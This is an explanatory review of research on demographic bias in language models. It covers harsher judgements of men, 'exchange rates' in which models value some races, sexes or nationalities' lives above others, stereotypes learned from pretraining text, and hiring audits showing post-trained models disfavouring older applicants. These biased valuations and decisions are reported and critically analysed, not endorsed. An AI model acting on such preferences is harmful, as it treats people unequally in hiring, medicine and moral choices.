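Bias in the scorer, Gemini, could have created some of the gap, because a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals the narrator's likely gender. Si and colleagues therefore had three people who weren't told the narrator's gender compare 200 pairs of replies. The majority agreed with Gemini about which reply was harsher or more sympathetic in 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the measure. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.4 reversed only 2.5% of the gaps. The difference in tone seems to be real, although its exact size depends on the scorer.

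The gap between partners could arise because models judge men more harshly or because they give more weight to harm done to women. In these scenarios, the narrator always wrongs a partner of the opposite sex, so switching the narrator's gender also switches the victim's. A model that judged men and women equally but gave more weight to harm done to women would still blame the men more.

The public and work conflicts help separate these explanations, because only the narrator's gender changes and the other person's stays unstated. Men still received more blame, which protectiveness towards female victims can't easily explain. But the gap in full blame was 6 points, compared with 23 between partners, and the gap in severity almost disappeared. Some of the larger gap between partners may therefore come from concern for the woman who was wronged.

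The two sets of scenarios also differ in subject, which confounds the comparison. Si and colleagues suggest that a public dispute gives a model fewer chances to attribute bad behaviour to insecurity or poor communication. A better test would present the same conflict with all four combinations of male and female narrators and victims, including same-sex couples. Fulgu and Capraro did this for violence in their bomb scenario, and found that the sex of each person affected GPT-4's answers. Adding a version with no stated gender would show whether models are unusually harsh to men or unusually lenient to women.

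Some difference might be defensible if a man's aggression towards his partner is more likely to cause injury than a woman's. That could justify a higher severity rating for physical coercion, where the severity gap was largest. But physical danger can't explain most of the gap in full blame, which was smallest for mild violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasion of privacy, at 26.

### Exchange rates between lives

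Other researchers have tried to measure how much value a model places on the lives of different groups. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced the method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They present a model with two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another, and require it to answer "A" or "B". They ask each question repeatedly and in both orders, which gives the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

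From many such choices, they estimate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. Because the model doesn't always choose the same way, the utility of an outcome *x* varies at random, with average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over another outcome *y* is Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))], where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

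For each group, Mazeika and colleagues then fit a curve that relates utility to the number of people, *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The slope *a* measures how much the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two groups have equal utility.

Suppose *a* is 1 for both groups, while *b* is larger by ln 20, or about 3.0, for the second group. If *b* is the first group's value, one life in the second group has a utility of *b* + ln 20. *N* lives in the first group have the same utility when ln *N* = ln 20, so *N* is 20 and the exchange rate is 20 to 1. Because *a* is the same for both groups, the rate is the same at any scale, and ten lives in the second group balance 200 in the first.

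The exchange rate depends as much on the slope, *a*, as on the difference between the groups. If *a* were 0.5 for both groups, the same difference in *b* would give a rate of 400 to 1, and if *a* were 2, the rate would be about 4.5 to 1. A model that barely responds to the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme rate from a slight preference. Suppose it chooses one group over an equal number from another 60% of the time, and chooses ten lives over one life in the same group only 60% of the time. If the random variation is the same throughout, the exchange rate is 10 to 1.

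Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that larger models' choices were more consistent with a single ranking of outcomes. They interpret this as evidence that models develop value systems rather than just repeating scattered opinions from their training data.

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium applied the method to race, sex and immigration status. Pirate Wires, which republished the post in *ai white lives dont matter* (2025), says the models were current in October 2025. GPT-5 valued white lives at one twentieth of non-white lives, and valued the non-white groups almost equally to one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at one eighth of Black lives and one eighteenth of South Asian lives.

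The gaps between men and women were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman at about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini valued a woman at 4.35 men. Grok 4 Fast was the only model Arctotherium found to be roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

The immigration results suggest that wording explains part of these rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category in that test and "illegal aliens" less than any category except immigration officers. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so the model was probably responding to the approval or hostility that each phrase conveys. The same could be true of racial labels.

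The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), ranks the preferences of newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3. It covers prominent people, companies, countries and lighter topics such as sports. It has no rankings by race or sex and no trades between lives, so it can't confirm or update Arctotherium's results.

The dashboard's questions also differ in meaning. To rank countries, the researchers ask the model which one it would rather see gain influence, or which it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could distrust a country's government and still value its citizens' lives as much as other people's. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that the model picks the higher-ranked option, not that it values that option ten times as much.

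### What forced choices can show

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o's preferences between countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, using either a four-point scale or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale. They averaged the ratings and didn't fit utility curves, so their scores are not exchange rates.

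One reply is that the neutral answer may only reflect what a model has learned to say about equality. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny having a preference when asked directly. A preference that appears only when a model is forced to choose could still matter, because some real decisions also force a choice, such as which patient gets a hospital's one free bed.

Mazeika and colleagues also argue that forced choices can register indifference. A model with no clear preference often picks "A" every time, or "B" every time, whatever the options are. Because each pair appears in both orders, this pattern averages out to 50%. Treating it as indifference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. A preference that remains after averaging therefore needs an explanation, but the explanation need not be that the model values some lives more than others. The question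 in the prompt is which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and news that patients in a poor country survived a terminal illness could imply that its healthcare has improved.

The context of the question also affects the exchange rates. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same kind of choice with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between a human life and a sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

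Trhlik and colleagues calculate an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, not as the number of lives that balance each other, so the factor of 2.47 can't be used to work out how far a rate of 20 to 1 would move. Their results do show a limit of the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that rankings correlated strongly across seven languages and several rewordings. A ranking that includes nuclear war and small sums of money can stay almost the same overall while the order of different groups' lives changes.

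A hint about what others prefer can change a model's forced choice, and not always in the intended direction. In one example from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), a model chose between a wealthier area and one with public housing. Survey results favouring the wealthier area raised its share of the model's choices from 14% to 48%, but survey results favouring the area with public housing also raised it, to 33%.

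Letting a model reason before it chooses may reduce the gaps. Mazeika wrote in an online discussion of the 2025 paper that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models did this. If so, the published rates better reflect how models choose without reasoning than with it. However, reasoning did not consistently reduce the gender gaps that Si and colleagues measured in Qwen models.

It's also unclear whether these preferences affect anything a model does outside the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) pairs outcomes of high and low fitted utility, such as saving people of a given religion or country, and compares the quality of models' work when each is at stake. The models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred. The utilities within each pair differed substantially, so too small a difference is unlikely to explain the result.

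Mazeika and colleagues, however, asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than answers of "A" or "B", but the questions were still hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, so forced choices can give consistent results when they have consequences, but these choices were between tasks, not groups of people.

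The hiring audits offer a rough comparison. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the same directions as Arctotherium did in most models, but their gaps never exceeded about 15 percentage points, and every applicant had a résumé that the model could judge. An exchange rate of 20 to 1 may therefore indicate which group a model would favour, but it greatly overstates how much the label would matter when the model has other evidence.

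## Associations learned from pretraining text

Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce whatever word patterns its corpus contains, so the model learns to link "nurse" with "she" in the same way it links "nurse" with "hospital".

Researchers often measure how strongly a corpus links two words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

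PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))]

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that a short window of text contains the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that it contains both *x* and *y*. Suppose a corpus has a million windows. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them and "she" in 100,000, or one in ten, so we would expect 100 windows to contain both words by chance. If 300 do, the ratio of actual to expected windows is 3 and the PMI is about 1.6. "He" appears in 200,000 windows, so we would expect 200 to contain both "he" and "nurse". If only 100 do, the ratio is one half and the PMI is −1.

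A PMI of zero doesn't guarantee that a model will use both pronouns equally often. Suppose "engineer" also appears in 1,000 windows, 200 of them with "he" and 100 with "she". Both PMIs are zero, because each pronoun appears with "engineer" as often as expected by chance. But a model that matched the corpus would write "he" about twice as often as "she", because "he" is twice as common in the corpus overall. A model can therefore favour men because the corpus links them to a particular job, or just because the corpus mentions men more.

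### When the associations appear

Yahia and colleagues tested whether models' stereotypes follow the word associations in their training text, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). They gave public checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The pairs came from two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106).

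In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining, and changed little after that. The model's general language ability also improved during those early steps. In a separate run with more closely spaced checkpoints, the score was 46.1% before training, 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000.

The scores before training show that 50% is not a reliable baseline. With random parameters, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 56.9% of the pairs about gender but only 20.7% of those about religion. It hadn't yet learned any stereotypes, so these preferences must have come from something else, such as how the software splits words into tokens. After 20,000 steps, training had moved the model about 21 points towards religious stereotypes, even though its score of 41.4% would suggest on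 its own that it leaned against them.

To compare the models with their training text, Yahia and colleagues calculated a PMI difference for each pair, which in the example is the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" minus that of "Italy" and "diligent". They based PMI on how often the words appear within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's training corpus. They then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in pairs with larger differences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such correlation before training, but from about step 2,000 it was consistently positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B and on both collections of sentences.

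The correlation with PMI is better evidence than the timing. Across checkpoints, the bias scores correlated strongly (between 0.80 and 0.96) with the model's general ability to predict text, but almost any two abilities would rise together because a model learns most things quickly at first. The PMI test avoids this problem by comparing different sentences at the same checkpoint.

It still doesn't prove that the word pairings caused the preferences. "Full of lazy people" may be a more natural phrase than "full of diligent people", whatever the country, and controlling for the frequency of single words wouldn't remove that difference.

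### Random seeds and data recipes

If models learn stereotypes from the corpus, changing the corpus should change their scores on bias benchmarks. To detect such a change, researchers need to know how much the scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues measured this with ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet.

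Scores for individual categories varied more between seeds. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points, although that is only 14 of the category's 72 pairs. The seeds with scores closest to 50% on one collection were not the closest on the other, so a developer couldn't reliably reduce bias by choosing a seed that scored well on one of them.

Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of text but otherwise in the same way. The effects of changing the mixture were inconsistent:

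- Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both collections, but moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance.
- Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. It raised the StereoSet score for both.

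The StereoSet score didn't change steadily with the mix of two corpora either. It was 60.97% for a model trained only on Dolma, a large open corpus, and 61.92% for one trained only on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus. A model trained on a mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49%, higher than both.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. If the standard deviation of a single run is 1.21 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.7, so a change of 1.85 points could easily arise by chance. A change of 3.70 points is less likely to be due to chance, but with 25 mixtures and many categories, chance would probably produce a few large differences. The comparison is approximate because the ten seeds came from a smaller model trained on a different corpus.

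These results don't show that the pretraining text is irrelevant, because all the mixtures consisted largely of English web text, and most of it probably contains the same stereotypes. Removing Reddit, for example, still leaves news articles, novels and other forums that associate nurses with women.

### Comparing a corpus with its model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for gender associations with 220 occupations in the Dolma corpus and then in OLMo 7B, an open model trained on it. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted male and female words, such as "he" and "daughter", in the sentences that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

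They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse", and counted the texts that used words for only one gender. The base model associated women with much the same occupations as the corpus did, but it wrote about women even less. On average, an occupation's gender split was 25 points from even in the corpus and 35 points from even in the model's texts. In farming, fishing and forestry, the female share was about 16 points lower in the model's texts than in the corpus.

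Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the gender imbalance, but some of the increase could come from how they counted. They discarded any generated text that mentioned both genders, but kept such sentences when counting the corpus. Suppose 60% of texts mention only men, 20% only women, and 20% both equally. Counting every mention, as they did for the corpus, gives 70% male, while discarding the mixed texts, as they did for the model, gives 75%.

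The corpus also underrepresented women compared with US employment statistics, so the model didn't simply learn who does each job. Thaler and colleagues compared raw counts without adjusting for male words being more common, so many of the 192 other occupations may, like the invented engineers, have no special link to men. Post-training raised the share of women but didn't remove the differences between occupations, a pattern that *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also reports.

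The evidence from medical text is less clear. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appear near words for different racial and gender groups in The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. They also measured the probability that Pythia and Mamba, another family of models, assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually members of a given group. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the results with official US prevalence figures for each group.

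They compared the rankings of groups with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau between the models' rankings and the real figures was near zero. The models' rankings usually matched The Pile better, especially for gender. But for race, the group a model ranked highest often wasn't the one that appeared most with the disease in The Pile. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for nearly every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. Larger models matched The Pile less closely on gender than smaller ones.

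Errors in the counts might explain part of the mismatch. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate racial uses of "white" and "black" from other uses at this scale, so a passage about white blood cells could count as a mention of White patients. Medical writing contains many such phrases, and White was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The test sentences may also have measured the models' preferences for particular wordings. Qwen1.5 models, for example, favoured Asian patients in Chinese and English sentences but Black patients in Spanish and French ones.

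*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) similarly compares the portrayal of diseases in commonly used training datasets with the biases that Zack and colleagues found in GPT-4, such as describing sarcoidosis patients as Black nearly every time. The comparison can show a resemblance between the datasets and GPT-4's biases, but nobody outside OpenAI can check which passages the model learned from, because the company has not published GPT-4's training data.

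### Women shown as younger

An association can also be common in the media but false. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of men and women in online images and videos with their ages in the US workforce. Census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but women were consistently younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. In pictures on IMDb, a film and television database, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. The researchers knew the celebrities' real ages, so the gap doesn't come from women looking younger than they are.

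Guilbeault and colleagues examined GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model trained on web pages. They measured how close its internal representations of 3,495 social roles were to words for male or female and for old or young. Roles that the model associated more with men also tended to be those it associated more with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the roles most associated with young people and women, while "chairman of the board" was among those most associated with older people and men. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

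In one experiment, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and the age they suggest. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants did better, and men gained about 0.04 points more per year of age than women did. Young women scored higher than young men, so the results don't show a simple preference for men.

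Guilbeault and colleagues showed experimentally, by changing the name, that gender affects the résumés ChatGPT writes. But they didn't change the model's training text, so the connection between online media and ChatGPT is only a correlation. They also used language models to measure bias in web text, rather than counting ages and genders in the text itself, so their results can't show how much of the bias was in the text and how much arose in training.

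Another experiment suggests how people could spread such a distortion. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations after searching Google for images of either the occupation or something unrelated. Those who had picked an image of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than those who had picked one of a man. If beliefs formed this way influence what people write, later models could learn the distortion from that writing.

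### Changing the text and retraining

To show that text causes an association, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia* with four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They returned to a checkpoint 7% before the end of pretraining and repeated the rest of the training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also changed the pronouns over the last 21% of pretraining.

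The models had to choose the pronoun in sentences from WinoBias, each of which mentions two occupations and a pronoun. After retraining, all four models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest went from usually choosing it to usually choosing the other one. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also moved away from the stereotype, though they fluctuated during training. The retrained models were only slightly worse at predicting text in general.

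This is good evidence that pronouns in the text affect a model's choice of pronoun, even late in pretraining. It's weaker evidence about occupations, because Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns everywhere. A model that had simply learned to write "she" more often would choose the stereotyped pronoun more often for nurses and less often for engineers. On a balanced test, its score would move towards 50% even if its associations with occupations hadn't changed. But that can't easily explain why the largest model's score went past 50%.

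In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more precise change to OLMo 2. They found WinoBias sentences that a checkpoint got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one. They then searched the text the model had seen just before that checkpoint for documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences, and swapped the stereotyped pronouns in them for the opposite gender. They retrained the model on the changed documents and, for comparison, on the originals, repeating each run three times because runs on identical data can differ slightly.

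The swap reduced the bias in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. This held for male-dominated occupations, where the swap changed "he" to "she", and for female-dominated ones, where it changed "she" to "he". The test also avoids the main weakness of the Pythia experiment, because the model had to choose which of the two occupations the pronoun referred to, and a general preference for "she" wouldn't favor either one.

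Some bias remained after the swap, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that word pairings are its only cause. A similar experiment on facts supports their caution. They took facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced every recent document that mentioned both terms. The retrained models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. The models might have used earlier documents or connected the two terms through a third term.

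*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) also suggests that the association between individual words and gender isn't the whole explanation. It measures how often models have no clear preference between "he" and "she" in sentences that contain little or no gendered language. On one set of 3,069 sentences, Pythia models had no clear preference in only 12% to 27% of them. That share changed by less than one percentage point when the test excluded sentences with words more strongly linked to one gender. The preferences might come from combinations of words, or from a general tendency to use one pronoun.

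### Other ways text could bias a decision

A corpus can also affect decisions by leaving people out. Developers' quality filters make such omissions more likely, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Filters trained to recognise writing like Wikipedia's tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and classifiers that remove toxic text often have racial and linguistic biases.

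Pretraining text could make a model's decisions less accurate for some groups without teaching it a stereotype. If most descriptions of a rash in a corpus concern pale skin, a model may recognise the rash less often in patients with dark skin, even if it does not associate those patients with any other disease. In a related paper, *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) report that models understand clinical jargon better when it appears more often in pretraining corpora, and that some terms common in real clinical notes rarely appear in those corpora.

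Text can also teach a model false medical claims directly. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) describes test questions built around such claims, including the claim that Black patients need fewer opioids because they have a higher pain threshold. A model that learned this claim could recommend too little pain treatment for Black patients even when the notes described their pain clearly. Jia and colleagues found that a significant number of documents in pretraining corpora support disputed medical claims, and that models can repeat these claims.

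Accurate statistics can cause a decision gap too. Suppose a symptom has two possible causes, A and B, which are equally common in women, while in men A is one eighth as common as B. With no other evidence, the probability of A is 50% for a woman and 11% for a man. A test result eight times as likely with A as with B raises these figures to 89% and 50%. If the result is instead 1,000 times as likely with A, they rise to 99.9% and 99.2%, and the gap almost disappears.

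This could explain why labels had much more influence in the ambiguous eating disorder cases than in the clear ones. It could also explain part of Wong's headache result, since idiopathic intracranial hypertension is much more common in women. However, a model may apply an accurate statistic to a question it doesn't bear on, such as how urgently a patient needs an examination. It may also count the same evidence twice, as some models may have done when they rated low-income children more at risk of obesity despite identical diets. And a model's statistics may be wrong, as Chen and colleagues found for most diseases they could check. Real differences between groups therefore don't by themselves justify a gap in medical decisions.

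Pretraining text also contains a lot of writing against discrimination, including laws, hiring guidelines and reports of experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Counting how often words appear near each other can't distinguish this writing from the prejudice it criticises. An article refuting the belief that Black patients feel less pain still places "Black" close to "less pain", although a model that processes the whole sentence can learn that the belief is false.

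Such writing might lead a model to favour a disadvantaged group. A prompt with two identical résumés, one under a Black-sounding name, resembles an account of a discrimination test, and most such accounts treat the rejection of the Black applicant as the wrong outcome. A base model that followed those accounts when continuing the prompt would favour that applicant without any post-training. If so, the preferences for women and Black applicants in many hiring audits wouldn't necessarily be overcorrection. Researchers could test this hypothesis with Nadkarni and colleagues' method by removing writing about discrimination and retraining the model.

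### From sentence probabilities to decisions

Most of the evidence about pretraining concerns the probabilities that small models assign to words and sentences, not their decisions about people. Yahia and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the two retraining experiments used models with at most about 7 billion. The test sentences also contain almost nothing except the stereotype, whereas a real case usually includes better evidence about the person.

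Small base models are also hard to test on anything closer to a decision. Yahia and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about people, such as whether a janitor or a scientist had failed classes at school. Bias scores for OLMo 2 1B and 7B were near zero, probably because the models tended strongly to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question. That tendency persisted after post-training. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the models were fair.

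It's also unclear how these results would change with model size. The larger models in *Cross-Care* followed the corpus less closely on gender, while changing the pronouns had a greater effect on the larger Pythia models. The tests differed, so both findings may be correct, but they don't support a confident prediction about a model hundreds of times larger.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) measures how readily models prescribe opioids to different groups, which is closer to a real decision. It compares models trained on a new 89-billion-token corpus of healthcare text with models trained on general web text. The models trained on healthcare text tended to overprescribe for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients, and to underprescribe for older people. The models trained on web text showed different patterns, and the results also varied with model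 architecture.

The choice of corpus therefore seems to affect decisions about treatment, but no one could have predicted how from the corpus's subject. Because two corpora differ in thousands of ways, comparing them can't show which passages were responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change only the text about one group, retrain the model, and run the same counterfactual audit on both versions. The model would have to be capable enough to make the decision, so the experiment would be much more expensive than swapping pronouns in a small model's training text.

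## What changes between a base model and its post-trained version

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is difficult because base models often don't answer the question. Even when one does, it may choose almost at random, and if most of the prompt has no effect on its answer, the demographic label won't either. A gap between demographic groups can then seem to arise in post-training when the base model's answers were too erratic to show it.

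OpenAI avoided this problem in an early comparison by starting with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on whether the user had a man's or a woman's name. GPT-4o judged whether the differences reflected harmful gender stereotypes. In four models, the stereotype ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

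Those models are now old, and the comparison can't show what SFT had already changed. Part of the improvement may have come from better answers, since a correct answer leaves less room for variation by name. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini responded to the prompt "What is 44:4" with information about infants for a user named Melissa and about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. The finished model divided 44 by 4 for both users and answered 11.

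### Ten model families choosing between applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models on a hiring decision. Each model came from a different developer and had between 14 and 35 billion parameters. Both versions received the same prompt, and the software restricted their output to one of the two applicants' names, so even the least reliable base model gave a usable answer 99.6% of the time.

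Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, with their names, job titles, degrees, colleges, graduation years and skills. Bone and colleagues drew these details from data on real job advertisements and online career profiles in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They wrote ten prompts per occupation and made eight versions of each by changing one applicant's name and graduation year while keeping the other applicant the same. The name suggested a Black or White man or woman, and the year implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

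They ran each version 20 times, with the altered applicant listed first in half the runs. That makes 121,600 calls per model (76 × 10 × 8 × 20). The callback rate for a version is the share of its 20 runs in which the model chose the altered applicant.

Bone and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each trait changed the callback rate. It holds constant the occupation and how closely the two applicants' titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy. To measure the effect of post-training, they combined the results from all 20 models and added a term for each trait that applies only to the post-trained ones. For age, the relevant part of the equation is:

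callback rate = … + *β* × older + *λ* × older × post-trained + …

"Older" is 1 if the altered applicant is in the older group and 0 otherwise, and "post-trained" is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. The gap between older and younger applicants is *β* in a base model and *β* + *λ* in a post-trained model, so *λ* is the change in the gap. A separate term accounts for any general change in how often models choose the altered applicant, regardless of that applicant's age.

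Base models chose older applicants an estimated 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones (*β* = −2.1). The gap was 3.6 points wider in post-trained models (*λ* = −3.6), for a total of 5.7 points. The 3.6 is a difference in percentage points, although Bone and colleagues describe it as "3.6% less likely". Applicants in a two-way choice are chosen about half the time, so the relative fall is closer to 7%.

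The table shows each model's gaps before and after post-training, in percentage points. A negative number means the model chose older, female or Black applicants less often than younger, male or White applicants, respectively.

| Model | Older applicants | Women | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 0 → −2 | +3 → 0 | +3 → 0 |
| Falcon H1 | −4 → −2 | +6 → +5 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 | −1 → −2 | +1 → +4 | −7 → 0 |
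| GLM 4 | −6 → −13 | 0 → 0 | +4 → +3 |
| Granite 4 | 0 → −10 | 0 → +4 | −6 → +1 |
| Ministral 3 | −2 → −6 | +2 → +2 | +1 → +1 |
| Moonlight | 0 → −5 | +1 → +1 | 0 → +5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0 → −5 | +3 → +10 | +1 → 0 |
| Olmo 3 | −5 → −9 | +3 → +2 | +2 → 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −3 → −1 | 0 → +2 | −1 → +1 |

Post-training shifted decisions against older applicants in eight of the ten models. Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted in their favour, by 1.2 and 1.7 points, but every post-trained model preferred younger applicants. When Bone and colleagues asked models to rate one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, post-training still slightly lowered older applicants' ratings, by 0.075 points relative to younger applicants' ratings.

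### Whether post-training created the age gap

The base versions of Granite 4, Moonlight and Nemotron Nano 3 showed no age gap, but they also gave almost no weight to whether an applicant's skills matched the vacancy. After post-training, all three gave skills more weight and preferred younger applicants. Post-training may have taught the models this preference. It may also have taught them to use more of the information in the profiles, which would let an association from pretraining affect their choices for the first time.

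More careful reading can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma 3's base version also gave little weight to skills. Its post-trained version gave them more weight than any other model did, yet its age gap hardly changed. Falcon H1 relied much more on skills after post-training, but its age gap shrank. GLM 4's base version already responded strongly to skills, and its age gap still doubled after post-training.

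It's also unclear what the models inferred from the graduation year. The profiles list a single job title and no career history, so an applicant who graduated in 1991 can have the same title and skills as one who graduated in 2020. A model might infer that the older applicant's career had stalled, or that their degree was out of date. Either inference would still hurt older applicants, but would need a different remedy from a simple preference for youth. Repeating the test with full career histories, in which the older applicant had progressed normally, would help separate these explanations.

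### Smaller and less consistent shifts for race and gender

Averaged over the ten models, post-training raised the callback rate of Black applicants by 1.5 points relative to White applicants, and that of women by 1.1 points relative to men. Nearly all of the racial shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions disfavoured Black applicants by 6 or 7 points, and post-training reduced the gap to about zero.

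Of the other eight, Moonlight moved 5 points towards Black applicants, while Ernie 4.5 and Olmo 3 moved 2 or 3 points away from them.

The racial gaps in the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 may also be partly an artefact of the answer format. The models answered by writing an applicant's name, and qualifications had little effect on these two base models' choices, so they might have written whichever name was more probable as text. Bhetwal and colleagues found that small models tend to prefer popular names. Black women did worst of the four groups in both base models, and the list of names for them includes uncommon ones such as Tomeka and Lawanda. Researchers could test this explanation by having the models answer "first" or "second" instead. The age result is less vulnerable to this problem because the answer doesn't include the graduation year.

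The gender shift also depended partly on one model, Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3 to 10 points. Without that model, the average shift falls from 1.1 to 0.5 points but remains statistically significant.

These figures may help explain why so many hiring audits find a preference for women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that all 22 gender biases it detected in six models favoured women, and suggests overcorrection as one possible cause. It adds that a clean test would compare a base model with a post-trained version whose training data was otherwise identical. The ten pairs come close to that. Their base versions already preferred women by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 points after post-training, so about two thirds of the preference in this experiment was present before post-training began.

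Other hiring tests give less support to that conclusion. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, which favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. It reports that alignment training increases the influence of these traits. Commercial assistants may also differ from the mid-sized open models that Bone and colleagues tested. But general favouritism towards disadvantaged groups does not easily explain the penalties for older and disabled applicants.

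### Greater agreement between models

If different models reject the same people, an applicant rejected by one employer's model may do no better with another's. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the runs. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

If each model favoured one of the two applicants at random, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. If all ten models always agreed, about half would be, because each choice rejects one of two people. The rise to 17.3% therefore shows that post-trained models agree more, which could be good or bad. The rate doesn't show how many people would fail to find any job, because an excluded applicant has lost to only one rival for one vacancy.

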